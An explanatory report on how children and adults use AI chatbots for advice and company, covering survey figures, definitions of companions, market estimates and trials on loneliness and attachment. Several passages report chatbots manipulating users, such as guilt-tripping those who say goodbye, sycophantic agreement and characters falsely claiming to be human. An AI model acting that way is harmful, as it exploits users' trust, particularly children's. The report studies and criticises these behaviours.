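Many more adults ask chatbots for personal advice than say they use them for company. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a poll for the price-comparison service Uswitch in which 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, most often health, money or career. If 64% of adults use chatbots, as Ofcom reports, that would be about two thirds of users, the same proportion as among the young people Gallup surveyed. Of those who had asked, 48% trusted the advice at least as much as a friend's or family member's.

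Only 23% of child users in the Internet Matters survey had sought advice. Some of the difference from the 43% figure for adults is probably real, because a ten-year-old has no career and little money to worry about, and chatbots became more widely used in the year between the two surveys. But "something personal" is also a broad category, and the 43% would include both an adult who asks which savings account to open and one who asks whether to leave a marriage.

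The Uswitch poll also asked about confiding in AI. Seventeen per cent of adults, and 35% of under-35s, had told AI something they had never told another person. People's reasons included its constant availability (22%), its privacy (20%) and not wanting to burden the people in their lives (12%). Confiding is hard to classify as either advice or company, because a person who tells AI a secret may want either, or may just want to put it into words. Ofcom's question about company might pick up some of these people, but probably not most of them.

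Mental health use appears to be much rarer than advice in general. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, compared with the 8% of adults in Ofcom's survey who had used them for "mental health purposes". Adults may do this more, or Ofcom's phrase may cover more than support, such as looking up the symptoms of anxiety for someone else. The rate among adolescents was markedly higher in marginalised and vulnerable groups, which fits the pattern Internet Matters found for friendship. The research found that chatbots supplemented other sources of help and did not replace them.

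### Companionship and loneliness

According to 404 Media, the young people in Gallup's study who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the others. This could be because chatbots make people lonely or because lonely people are more likely to try them.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones use AI as a companion, as do 230 of the other 800. That makes 330 users, or 33%, the same share as in Gallup's study. Of these users, 100 (30%) are lonely, compared with 100 (15%) of the 670 non-users. Users are therefore twice as likely to be lonely, even though AI has not made anyone in this example lonelier.

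These numbers are invented. The effect could also run the other way, or in both directions. A third factor, such as moving to a new town, could lead people both to feel lonely and to talk to chatbots. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the same people's loneliness before and after they started using a companion chatbot, or randomly assign some people to use one.

In Gallup's study, most of the young people who used AI as a companion also had a strong friendship in person. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one such friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did. People can be lonely and still have a good friend, so this is compatible with the correlation.

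Of the adults in the Uswitch poll, 21% said they had opened up more to friends and family since turning to AI, and 16% said they had opened up less. But people are not always good judges of how a habit has changed them, and those who have withdrawn from others may be the least likely to notice.

### Whether the headline fits the figure

Ofcom's headline was about how many people use chatbots, and the line beneath it said that children and adults were "both turning to them for companionship". This is true of some of them, but the line gives no number, and a reader who has just seen "eight in 10" could easily assume that the habit is common. Among child users, 9% gave company as a reason and 54% gave questions and interests, so company would be an odd choice for a newspaper report that mentioned only one reason.

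A regulator has good reason to mention children using chatbots for company. The habit may involve 600,000 children, which matters particularly if vulnerable children are more likely to have it, and it is less widely known than pupils' use of ChatGPT for homework. A broader definition of companionship would cover many more people, since roleplay alone would include about a third of teenagers. But that group includes teenagers who roleplay a story about a knight and a dragon or practise their French. For company in the ordinary sense, Ofcom's figures support a more modest claim, that about one in eleven children who use chatbots say they do so for company or someone to talk to.

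## What an AI companion is

A narrow definition of "AI companion" covers only specialised apps and sites such as Replika, which its maker sells as a friend, while a broad one also includes the best-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT. The children who told Ofcom that they used a chatbot for company could have meant Replika, or they could have meant ChatGPT, which they may also use for maths.

### Ofcom's discussion paper

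Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* explores how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. The work was among Ofcom's AI plans for 2026/27, which Wiggin says include research on trust and chatbots, covering the safety implications of companions. Like the other discussion papers in Ofcom's AI series, it places no duties on companies. An earlier paper in the series, *The Era of Answer Engines*, explained how AI search works, which firms dominate it and what problems it poses for consumers.

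Ofcom looks beyond individual harmful messages, according to Children of the Digital Age, an online safety education site that has published a series of articles on the paper. The site's *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026) explains that one of Ofcom's concerns is excessive agreement, in which a chatbot's replies favour the user's view over accurate or useful feedback. Its *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026) says Ofcom also highlights a Harvard Business School study of companion apps whose replies put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave.

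Children of the Digital Age's *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026) reports Ofcom's finding that half of the British adults who had interacted with an AI character felt emotionally connected to it. Since 12% of adults had talked with such characters, this is about 6% of all adults, or 4% if the 12% refers only to chatbot users. The estimate of half is based on between 160 and 250 people, so its margin of error is six to eight percentage points.

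Among chatbot users aged 8 to 17, 69% felt supported by the chatbot they used. Only 9% gave company as a reason for using one, so at least 60% felt supported without naming company. "Supported" is a broad word, though, and could describe a child who understood fractions with a chatbot's help. The same article puts teenage roleplay at exactly 35% of recent chatbot users aged 13 to 17. The "just over a third" in press reports is therefore a share of users, and the share of all teenagers is slightly lower.

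Supporters and critics of companions often point to the same features. For example, a companion that is always available could relieve one person's loneliness but take the place of another person's friends. The hopes listed by the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) include support at any hour, a place to practise social skills and relief from loneliness. The risks it lists include lost friendships, distorted expectations of intimacy and emotional dependence.

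### How a chatbot comes to seem like a friend

Suppose a firm wants to sell a companion called Maya. It starts with a language model that has no name and no history with the customer. The firm writes an instruction saying that Maya is 24, works as a nurse, teases people gently and loves hill walking. The software puts this text at the start of every conversation, usually hidden from the customer, and the model generates replies that fit it. If the customer asks how Maya's day was, the reply may describe a long shift on the ward. The same model would reply as a patient maths tutor if the instruction described one.

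The software also supplies the companion's memory. Within one conversation, it sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. To carry a detail over to another day, the software has to save it, for example as a short note that the customer has a driving test on Friday. On Friday it adds the note to the text the model receives, and Maya asks how the test went. The software has only retrieved a line of text, but the customer may feel that someone has been thinking about them all week.

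The replies also need the right emotional tone. If the customer writes that they failed the test, the model can detect disappointment in the words and respond with sympathy. Developers can strengthen this tendency through training. In a *Nature* study that Children of the Digital Age summarises, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five existing models to respond more warmly. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* uses the term "emulated empathy" for chatbots that invite people to share personal information and then act as if they care. A sympathetic question can draw out more detail, which the software saves and uses to make its next reply more personal, and this can encourage the customer to share more.

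A voice or a face adds cues that people normally get from one another. *Children of the Digital Age* describes a study in which Xu and colleagues had 119 children aged four to eight take part in a storytelling activity with a chatbot, an adult in the room or an adult heard through a speaker. The children attributed fewer feelings and sensations to the chatbot than to the adult they could see, but the difference was less clear when they could only hear the adult. Young children may therefore rely partly on seeing a person to decide what can feel, and an avatar gives a chatbot a visible form. Voice may also change what people talk about. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* cites OpenAI experiments in which voice could more than double the frequency of casual conversation.

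A chatbot normally replies only when someone writes to it. A firm can make it write first by running the model on a timer and sending the result as a notification. If a chatbot called Maya writes first on Friday evening, the message looks much like a text from a friend and gives the customer a reason to open the app.

Finally, the firm can charge for parts of the relationship. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* describes in-app currencies and subscriptions that unlock explicit content or unlimited interaction. Some platforms also pay the creators of popular characters based on measures such as the number of messages, so a creator earns more from a character that keeps people writing. These are business decisions, and a firm could make different ones with the same model. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) similarly argues that the results of using AI for emotional support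 depend on design choices.

A person can feel attached to Maya without believing that she is real or has feelings. In a UK survey of users aged 13 to 18, 56% believed that AI systems used for companionship could think or understand, but 77% said they could not feel, according to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026). Younger children also make such distinctions. In a German study by Rosada and Krämer, most of the primary school children believed that a chatbot genuinely wanted to help them, but they were less confident that it could keep a secret. A child who is told that Maya is a computer program may therefore already know it.

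### Sold as a companion, or used as one

Some organisations define a companion by its design and marketing. *Talking to machines* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says that firms usually promote companions, such as Character.AI and Anima AI, as a way to find friendship or emotional support, whereas they generally present AI assistants as tools for tasks, information and learning. AIBM similarly distinguishes products built for attachment from general-purpose AI. Autonomy looks for features including a persona, an avatar, a personality the user can customise and long-term memory, and names Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as examples.

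A definition of this kind is easy to apply. A firm knows before launch whether it is marketing its product as a friend, and a regulator can check the advertisements. But the firm could delete the word "friend" from its advertisements without changing the product. A test based on features avoids that problem but doesn't clearly separate assistants from companions, because, as eSafety notes, both now share features such as memory and personalisation. Some firms sell both in one app. In July 2025, xAI added companion characters for paying subscribers to the app for Grok, its general-purpose chatbot.

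The other way is to define a companion by its use, as any chatbot people confide in, which covers far more people. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes the survey behind the Bangor University figures, which McStay ran with Vian Bakir in 2025. They screened 1,279 UK teenagers and found that 1,009 (79%) used an AI companion. Of these users, 78% used ChatGPT. The main reason they gave was getting advice, and only about 5% mentioned romance or sex.

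The 79% is almost the same as Autonomy's figure of four in five. Autonomy's figure probably also includes many ChatGPT users, even though its examples of companions are specialised products.

The share of teenagers who count as having an AI companion depends on how much use the definition requires. A third of the teenage users in the Bangor survey used a companion on most days, which is about 26% of all the teenagers screened. Just over half of the users, or about 40% of all those screened, had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. Confiding once is a weak test of companionship, since a person might also tell a stranger something serious. If only romance or sex counted, the share would be about 4%.

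Adults show a similar gap between the two definitions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that, in a survey of 2,000 people, a quarter of regular users of language models sought meaningful conversation from them. Only a small minority engaged with AI characters on companion apps and websites.

Defining an AI companion by how people use it describes their lives better but would make a poor rule for companies. One customer may confide in ChatGPT while another uses it to check spelling, and OpenAI could tell them apart only by analysing their conversations, including the ones people most want to keep private. The way a person uses a chatbot can also change over time. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* introduces the idea of "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop during repeated interaction,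 so nobody can fully specify them in advance. For example, someone who signed up for help with job applications might, after being rejected, start confiding in the chatbot.

### Five hard cases

The two definitions give different answers for several well-known products.

| Case | Companion by design? | Companion by use? |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | For people who confide in it |
| Character.AI | Yes | For some users; others are playing out stories |
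| ChatGPT as a confidant | No | Yes |
| Snapchat's My AI | Disputed | Depends on the user |
| A chatbot that claims to be human | Depends on the product | Possibly, though the user may not know it is AI |

Replika is the easiest product to classify as an AI companion, because its marketing, which McStay quotes, calls it "the AI friend to fall in love with". But someone who deletes it after ten minutes has only tried a companion product, and Replika hasn't become their companion.

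Character.AI lets people talk to a very large number of characters, and the most popular ones are not mainly sources of comfort. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* found that half of the ten characters with the most interactions came from existing anime or games, including the top four. The leading anime character had four times as many interactions as the most popular caring one. Character.AI publishes no ranking, so the researchers compiled one from the site's interaction counts in April 2025 and discussions on Reddit. The ranking suggests many users come for fiction, though a long story with a favourite character can also be company.

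Most use of ChatGPT has nothing to do with companionship, but it has so many users that its use for companionship may exceed the use of all specialised companion products combined.

Snapchat's My AI is harder to classify. Snapchat lists it among a child's contacts, next to real friends, which suggests it is a friend too, even if the child asks it only about homework. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* counts it as a companion and estimates that 150 million of Snapchat's 850 million users, about 18%, engage with it. A definition based strictly on marketing might exclude it, since Snapchat is mainly a messaging app and the chatbot answers all kinds of questions.

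Chatbots that claim to be human are easy to find. In *The Ticker Tape*, an article for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, Phillips describes asking several chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One character on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am" and asked why the user wanted to know. A character based on Oscar Wilde also claimed to be human. An adult who knows that Wilde died in 1900 will take this as part of the act, but the first reply could mislead someone, particularly a child.

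A false claim to be human does not by itself make a chatbot a companion. A bank's customer service chatbot that made the same claim would be deceptive, but it would not be a companion. The claim does cause problems for surveys, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night and believes it is a person would answer no to a question about AI companions.

### How large the market is

Estimates of the market depend on the same choice. The two UK figures already quoted from *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, 46 million to 91 million monthly visits and a 44% share for romantic and sexual sites, have different bases. Multiplying them would overstate visits to romantic and sexual sites at 20 million to 40 million, when the paper counts only 5.2 million.

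The explanation lies in the method. The researchers searched the internet for terms such as "AI companion" and "AI friend" and chose 110 platforms for which they could find data. Seven of these were general-purpose products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They took traffic figures for January to March 2025 from a free trial of SimilarWeb, a web analytics service. For the general-purpose products, they then had to estimate how many visits were for companionship, and they used two studies with very different results:

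- Anthropic had analysed about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers combined its categories for emotional conversation, companionship and roleplay to get 3.4%.
- OpenAI had run a month-long experiment with ChatGPT. From the roughly 327 participants who could talk about anything they liked, the researchers took 17.3% for emotional support alone and 39.8% as their highest estimate.

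If 5.2 million visits are 44% of the total, the total is about 11.8 million, which must cover only specialised platforms and not ChatGPT and its rivals. The other 34 million to 79 million visits in the headline range are therefore estimates of companionship use on general-purpose chatbots. The lower end of the range appears to use the 17.3% from OpenAI's experiment, although the researchers chose 3.4% as their lowest estimate. With 3.4%, the range would start at about 19 million.

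| What counts as a companion | Monthly UK visits, early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Specialised platforms only | About 12 million |
| Also general-purpose chatbots, if 3.4% of use is companionship | About 19 million |
| The same, at 17.3% | 46 million |
| The same, at 39.8% | 91 million |

Even the 12 million is uncertain. The free trial gave the researchers much less information on mobile apps than on websites, so they probably missed a lot of use. On the other hand, they counted 19 "transaction" products, a group that includes scheduling assistants, which few people would call companions. The paper also gives a total of 103 specialised products, but its four types add up to 107.

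Worldwide, the average visitor to a romantic or sexual site came about three times a month. If UK visitors did the same, 5.2 million visits would mean about 1.7 million people, or fewer if some used several sites. People used platforms that mix friendship, romance and practical help much more, averaging 16 visits a month of about six minutes each. That is more than an hour and a half a month, compared with 15 minutes for the romantic and sexual sites.

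None of this shows how many visitors were children. The paper reports that 18- to 24-year-olds made up nearly 39% of users on the romantic and mixed platforms, but the researchers suspect many of them were under 18. They cite an Ofcom finding that a third of children had a social media profile with a false age of 18 or over.

The figures are also old for such a fast-growing market. UK visits to mixed platforms were rising by 24.6% a month in early 2025. That rate would produce a fourteenfold increase in a year, so it should not be extrapolated from a few months. More recent figures from SCL show that Novi's AI character service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, of whom between 2% and 5% were in the UK.

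### Defining the feature instead of the product

McStay proposes a third approach. In June 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban under-18s from romantic companion chatbots and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. Nobody has yet defined that phrase. McStay thinks a rule focused on romance would miss most of what teenagers do with chatbots, and wants the phrase to refer to a feature that any chatbot can have.

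The defining feature of an AI companion is emulated empathy. McStay distinguishes weak empathy, which means detecting and responding to a person's emotional state without feeling anything, from strong empathy, which includes feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. Today's AI has only the weak kind. A product emulates empathy when its makers design it to appear to have the strong kind. For example, a chatbot that says "That sounds painful. Is there someone you can talk to?" responds to distress without claiming to feel anything, while one that says "I hate seeing you hurt, and I'll always be here" gives the impression that it cares.

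The terms come from IEEE 7014.1-2026, a recommended practice published in June 2026 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards. It applies to general-purpose AI that firms market as companions, assistants or agents and that emulates empathy to build a relationship with the user. Its 29 recommendations address topics such as deception, manipulation, unhealthy relationships and child protection. They include explaining weak empathy to new users, repeating this in long sessions, looking for early signs of dependency and directing distressed users to human help.

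McStay chaired the working group that wrote the standard, so he is recommending his own group's work to regulators. He acknowledges that it will have little effect until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, purchasing requirements or guidance.

The approach handles some of the hard cases better than the other two. It would cover ChatGPT when its replies express affection, but not Replika when it helps with a shopping list. It would also cover the reply Phillips got after asking a chatbot on the companion site Nastia whether it was human. The chatbot said it was not quite human but felt "very much alive", a claim that a notice saying "this is an AI" would not correct. According to McStay, New York already requires companion services to remind users regularly that the program cannot feel human emotion, which comes closer to correcting it.

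Nearly every chatbot sounds friendly, which makes a broad definition difficult. McStay himself says that every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm emulates empathy, so a law restricting all emulated empathy for under-18s would affect a chatbot that congratulates a ten-year-old on a spelling test. He also expects well-funded developers to argue that their products fall just outside any broad definition.

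The UK government's product-safety guidance for education suggests a narrower test. McStay quotes the government's concern about systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood" or try to cultivate personal relationships with users. An inspector could check a transcript for phrases like "I missed you", which implies an emotion, unlike "Well done". But a child could come to depend on a chatbot that never claims to feel anything, because it answers at any hour.

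## Harm in one reply and harm that builds up

A chatbot can harm a child with a single message. If it encourages a 13-year-old to attempt suicide or sends them sexual content, anyone who reads the message can see what is wrong with it. The Online Safety Act's categories of harmful content mostly describe this kind of harm.

Relational harm builds up over many exchanges, and no single message has to break a rule. A child may come to depend on a chatbot, keep talking because its replies make it hard to leave, or see less of their friends. For example, "I'm always here for you" is kind to read once, but a child who reads it every night for a year may stop ringing anyone else.

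| What happens | What a moderator sees in one reply | Where the harm lies |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a child instructions for self-harm | Harmful content | In the message |
| A chatbot asks a child to stay whenever they say goodnight | A slightly clingy remark | In the repetition |
| A chatbot takes a child's side in every quarrel for months | Sympathy | In the repetition |
| A chatbot agrees with a person's delusion for weeks, then approves a dangerous plan | Only the last reply looks alarming | In both |

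The last case is the hardest to classify. A filter might block the final reply, but by then the chatbot has agreed with the person for weeks, and they may act on the plan anyway.

### What US states allege against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. They are suing under consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered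 safeguards.

The allegations cover both kinds of harm. Dangerous medical advice or help planning a shooting would appear in individual replies that a court could read. The states also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called the chatbot a "fake friend". To prove this part of the case, the states would probably need records of long conversations and evidence about how OpenAI designed the product.

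OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. It also said AI policy should apply to the whole industry, not to one company. Break reminders are a response to relational harm, since they depend on how long someone has been talking and not on what the chatbot has said.

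Florida sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia did in September, and the company also faces dozens of private suits. All of these are allegations. If a court upheld one, it would establish what happened to particular people, but not how often it happens. A transcript can show what a chatbot told someone before they harmed themselves, but it can't show on its own whether they would have harmed themselves anyway.

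### An argument with four premises

The argument that companion chatbots cause children relational harm has four premises:

- Children use chatbots for company.
- The design of the products rewards attachment.
- Attachment displaces other people or distorts a child's judgment.
- The effect lasts.

The argument needs all four to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. Even if the argument fails, chatbots might still do harm in some other way.

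### Children use chatbots for company

Ofcom's November survey supports this premise for only about 7% of children online. One objection is that a harm confined to this group is weak evidence about the other children who use chatbots.

But the group may grow if people who start using chatbots for other reasons later use them for companionship. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers allowed for how much companionship they had wanted at first. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the share who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%.

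These adults had chosen a site full of AI characters, so a child who uses ChatGPT for help with fractions may not drift in the same way. But teenagers use the same products for many purposes. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes a continuum from homework, through rehearsing difficult conversations, to seeking comfort.

### The design rewards attachment

The most direct evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School study that Ofcom highlights. The study tested six popular companion apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. Across 1,200 goodbyes, 37% of the replies used one of six tactics to keep the user chatting. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would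 miss, such as a selfie the companion had just taken.

The researchers then tried such replies on 3,300 US adults. The most effective tactic led to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as an ordinary farewell. Most people send very little after saying goodbye, so 14 times as much may still be only a few messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

A companion can use these tactics only if the user says goodbye, and many people just close the app. Across three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them. If companions replied manipulatively to 37% of those farewells, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include such a reply. The rate would be higher for the most engaged users, who said goodbye in more than half of their conversations.

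*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five companion apps, found many features borrowed from games and many "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 general-purpose models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much their replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

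In the Harvard experiments, the manipulative tactics that kept people talking also made them more likely to say they would leave the app and speak badly of it. That gives a firm that wants to keep its customers for years a reason to avoid these tactics. But a firm that measures success by minutes of use might notice the increase in use long before it noticed that it was losing customers.

Another objection is that firms are giving people what they want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Most (54.6%) wanted to keep talking to the one that agreed. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, and did not choose it for the quality of its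 advice. This weakens the charge that firms impose flattery on unwilling customers, but it supports the premise, because a firm that follows its users' preferences will end up with a product that encourages attachment.

### Attachment displaces people or distorts judgment

The best evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

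Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, enough to move a person in the middle of a group of 100 past about four others. The two-week group also had more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more socially supported (0.10). Their working hours and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

This is good evidence for displacement, but attachment seems to have had little to do with it. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. If children are similar, using chatbots for homework may matter too, because a child who asks ChatGPT about fractions has one less reason to ask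 a classmate or a parent.

The experiment has weaknesses. All participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most dependent on it. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have made a special effort to be sociable. In the one-day group, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed.

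Ibrahim and colleagues tested something closer to attachment. They assigned 1,364 US participants to discuss personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and that comparison seems to explain the difference in satisfaction.

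The evidence on judgment is weaker. After one conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. But the three-week trial found no effect on intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that one may be wrong. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with an agreeable chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person. Other researchers have found that one such conversation can make people less willing to consider their own part in a quarrel, so the question remains open. All these experiments were short, and a teenager with little practice at resolving quarrels might respond differently.

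### The effect lasts

A UK experiment gives some evidence that attachment can grow even as enjoyment fades. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship, and assigned each person to one.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was four points. People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, because the warmest put some people off.

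Kirk and colleagues treat wanting something more while liking it less as a possible early sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. About one extra person showed it for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it was one extra person for every 11. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or wellbeing. A month of such use therefore seems to make some people attached without leaving the average person better or worse off.

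Other trials show little sign of lasting harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks, and found no overall effect on their social health or relationships. But a trial with about 90 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is four times the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. The trial therefore makes a large average effect unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one.

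Some people also stop on their own. Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users a year later, and 108 of them (25%) had given it up. Those who had used it most intensively were the most likely to continue, perhaps because they had become dependent on it or because they liked it more.

The experiment in giving up AI can support either side. Two weeks after it ended, the people who had stopped for longer were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations, so the effect of a short break lasted after the break ended. They also reported using AI less, which may explain why the effect lasted. But if people feel less lonely after two weeks without AI, whatever effect AI had on them was at least partly reversible.

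### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Several widely reported findings, such as Gallup's link between loneliness and using AI as a friend, are correlations, so the effect could run in either direction. A randomised trial can separate cause from effect, but only for what the researchers assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI report a four-week trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups of about 109 people.

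The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot for longer had worse results on these measures, whichever group they were in. Nobody assigned the amount of use, so this second finding is only a correlation, even though it comes from a trial. The researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but not for everything that might have happened to them during the month. For example, someone who lost a job in the second week might have become lonelier and also had more time to chat.

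Participants were also slightly less lonely on average at the end of the trial, but it would be equally unjustified for companies to cite this as evidence of a benefit, because every group used a chatbot. Some people may have joined when they were unusually lonely and would have felt better a month later anyway.

Studies that follow people for longer show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They report that people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, and that isolation also predicted later increases in chatbot use. Folk told 404 Media, in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that both effects were small, and cautioned against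 calling the pattern a spiral.

Even when chatbot use comes before greater loneliness, it may not be the cause. Suppose a girl moves to a new school in January. She talks to a chatbot more in February because she has nobody to sit with, and by June she is lonelier because she still hasn't made friends. The move could have caused both the chatbot use and the extra loneliness. The result also depended on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but did not find that chatbot use reduced connection.

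The study of Character.AI users has a similar problem. People who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing, but Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only in the second survey. They can't tell whether chatbot use replaced time with friends or whether people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them.

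Together, the randomised trials suggest that everyday AI use has a small effect on loneliness and that warm chatbots affect attachment. They don't support the claim that chatbots account for most of the loneliness among people who use them for company.

### The case for benefit

A 15-year-old lies awake at two in the morning because of something happening at home. His parents are part of the problem, his friends are asleep and might gossip, and he can't afford a counsellor. A chatbot costs him little or nothing, answers at once and keeps responding when he tells the same story for the fifth time. Autonomy lists low cost, constant availability and a non-judgmental manner among the possible advantages of AI companions. Twelve percent of child users told Internet Matters that they had no one else to speak to, and without a chatbot they may not talk to anyone.

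Experiments in De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and it continued to reduce their loneliness, mainly, it seemed, because they felt heard. People also underestimated how much better they would feel, so some who could benefit may never try one.

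De Freitas led both this research and the study of manipulative goodbyes. The findings are compatible, because a companion can relieve someone's loneliness for an evening and also make it hard for them to leave the conversation.

Chatbots may also help people talk to one another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, while the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots built for health support than for companions. Pooled results from randomised trials with adolescents and young adults show that health support chatbots reduce distress by a small to moderate amount. But firms design those products to treat a problem,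 so the results do not show that an AI girlfriend would have the same effect.

The main evidence against a lasting benefit comes from a trial with 296 first-year university students in Canada. For two weeks, each texted a student they did not know, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, 404 Media reports, compared with about 2% in each of the other groups. Students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal.

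This need not contradict the earlier result, since people may feel less lonely for an hour after a good conversation but no less lonely after a fortnight. The trial may also have put the chatbot at a disadvantage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the student pairs had briefly met in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations.

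Also, not everyone has a stranger to text every day. The researchers suggest that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults, than to students surrounded by potential friends. Dunn, who worked on the trial, compares chatbots to crisps, which a starving person should eat but which should not replace meals.

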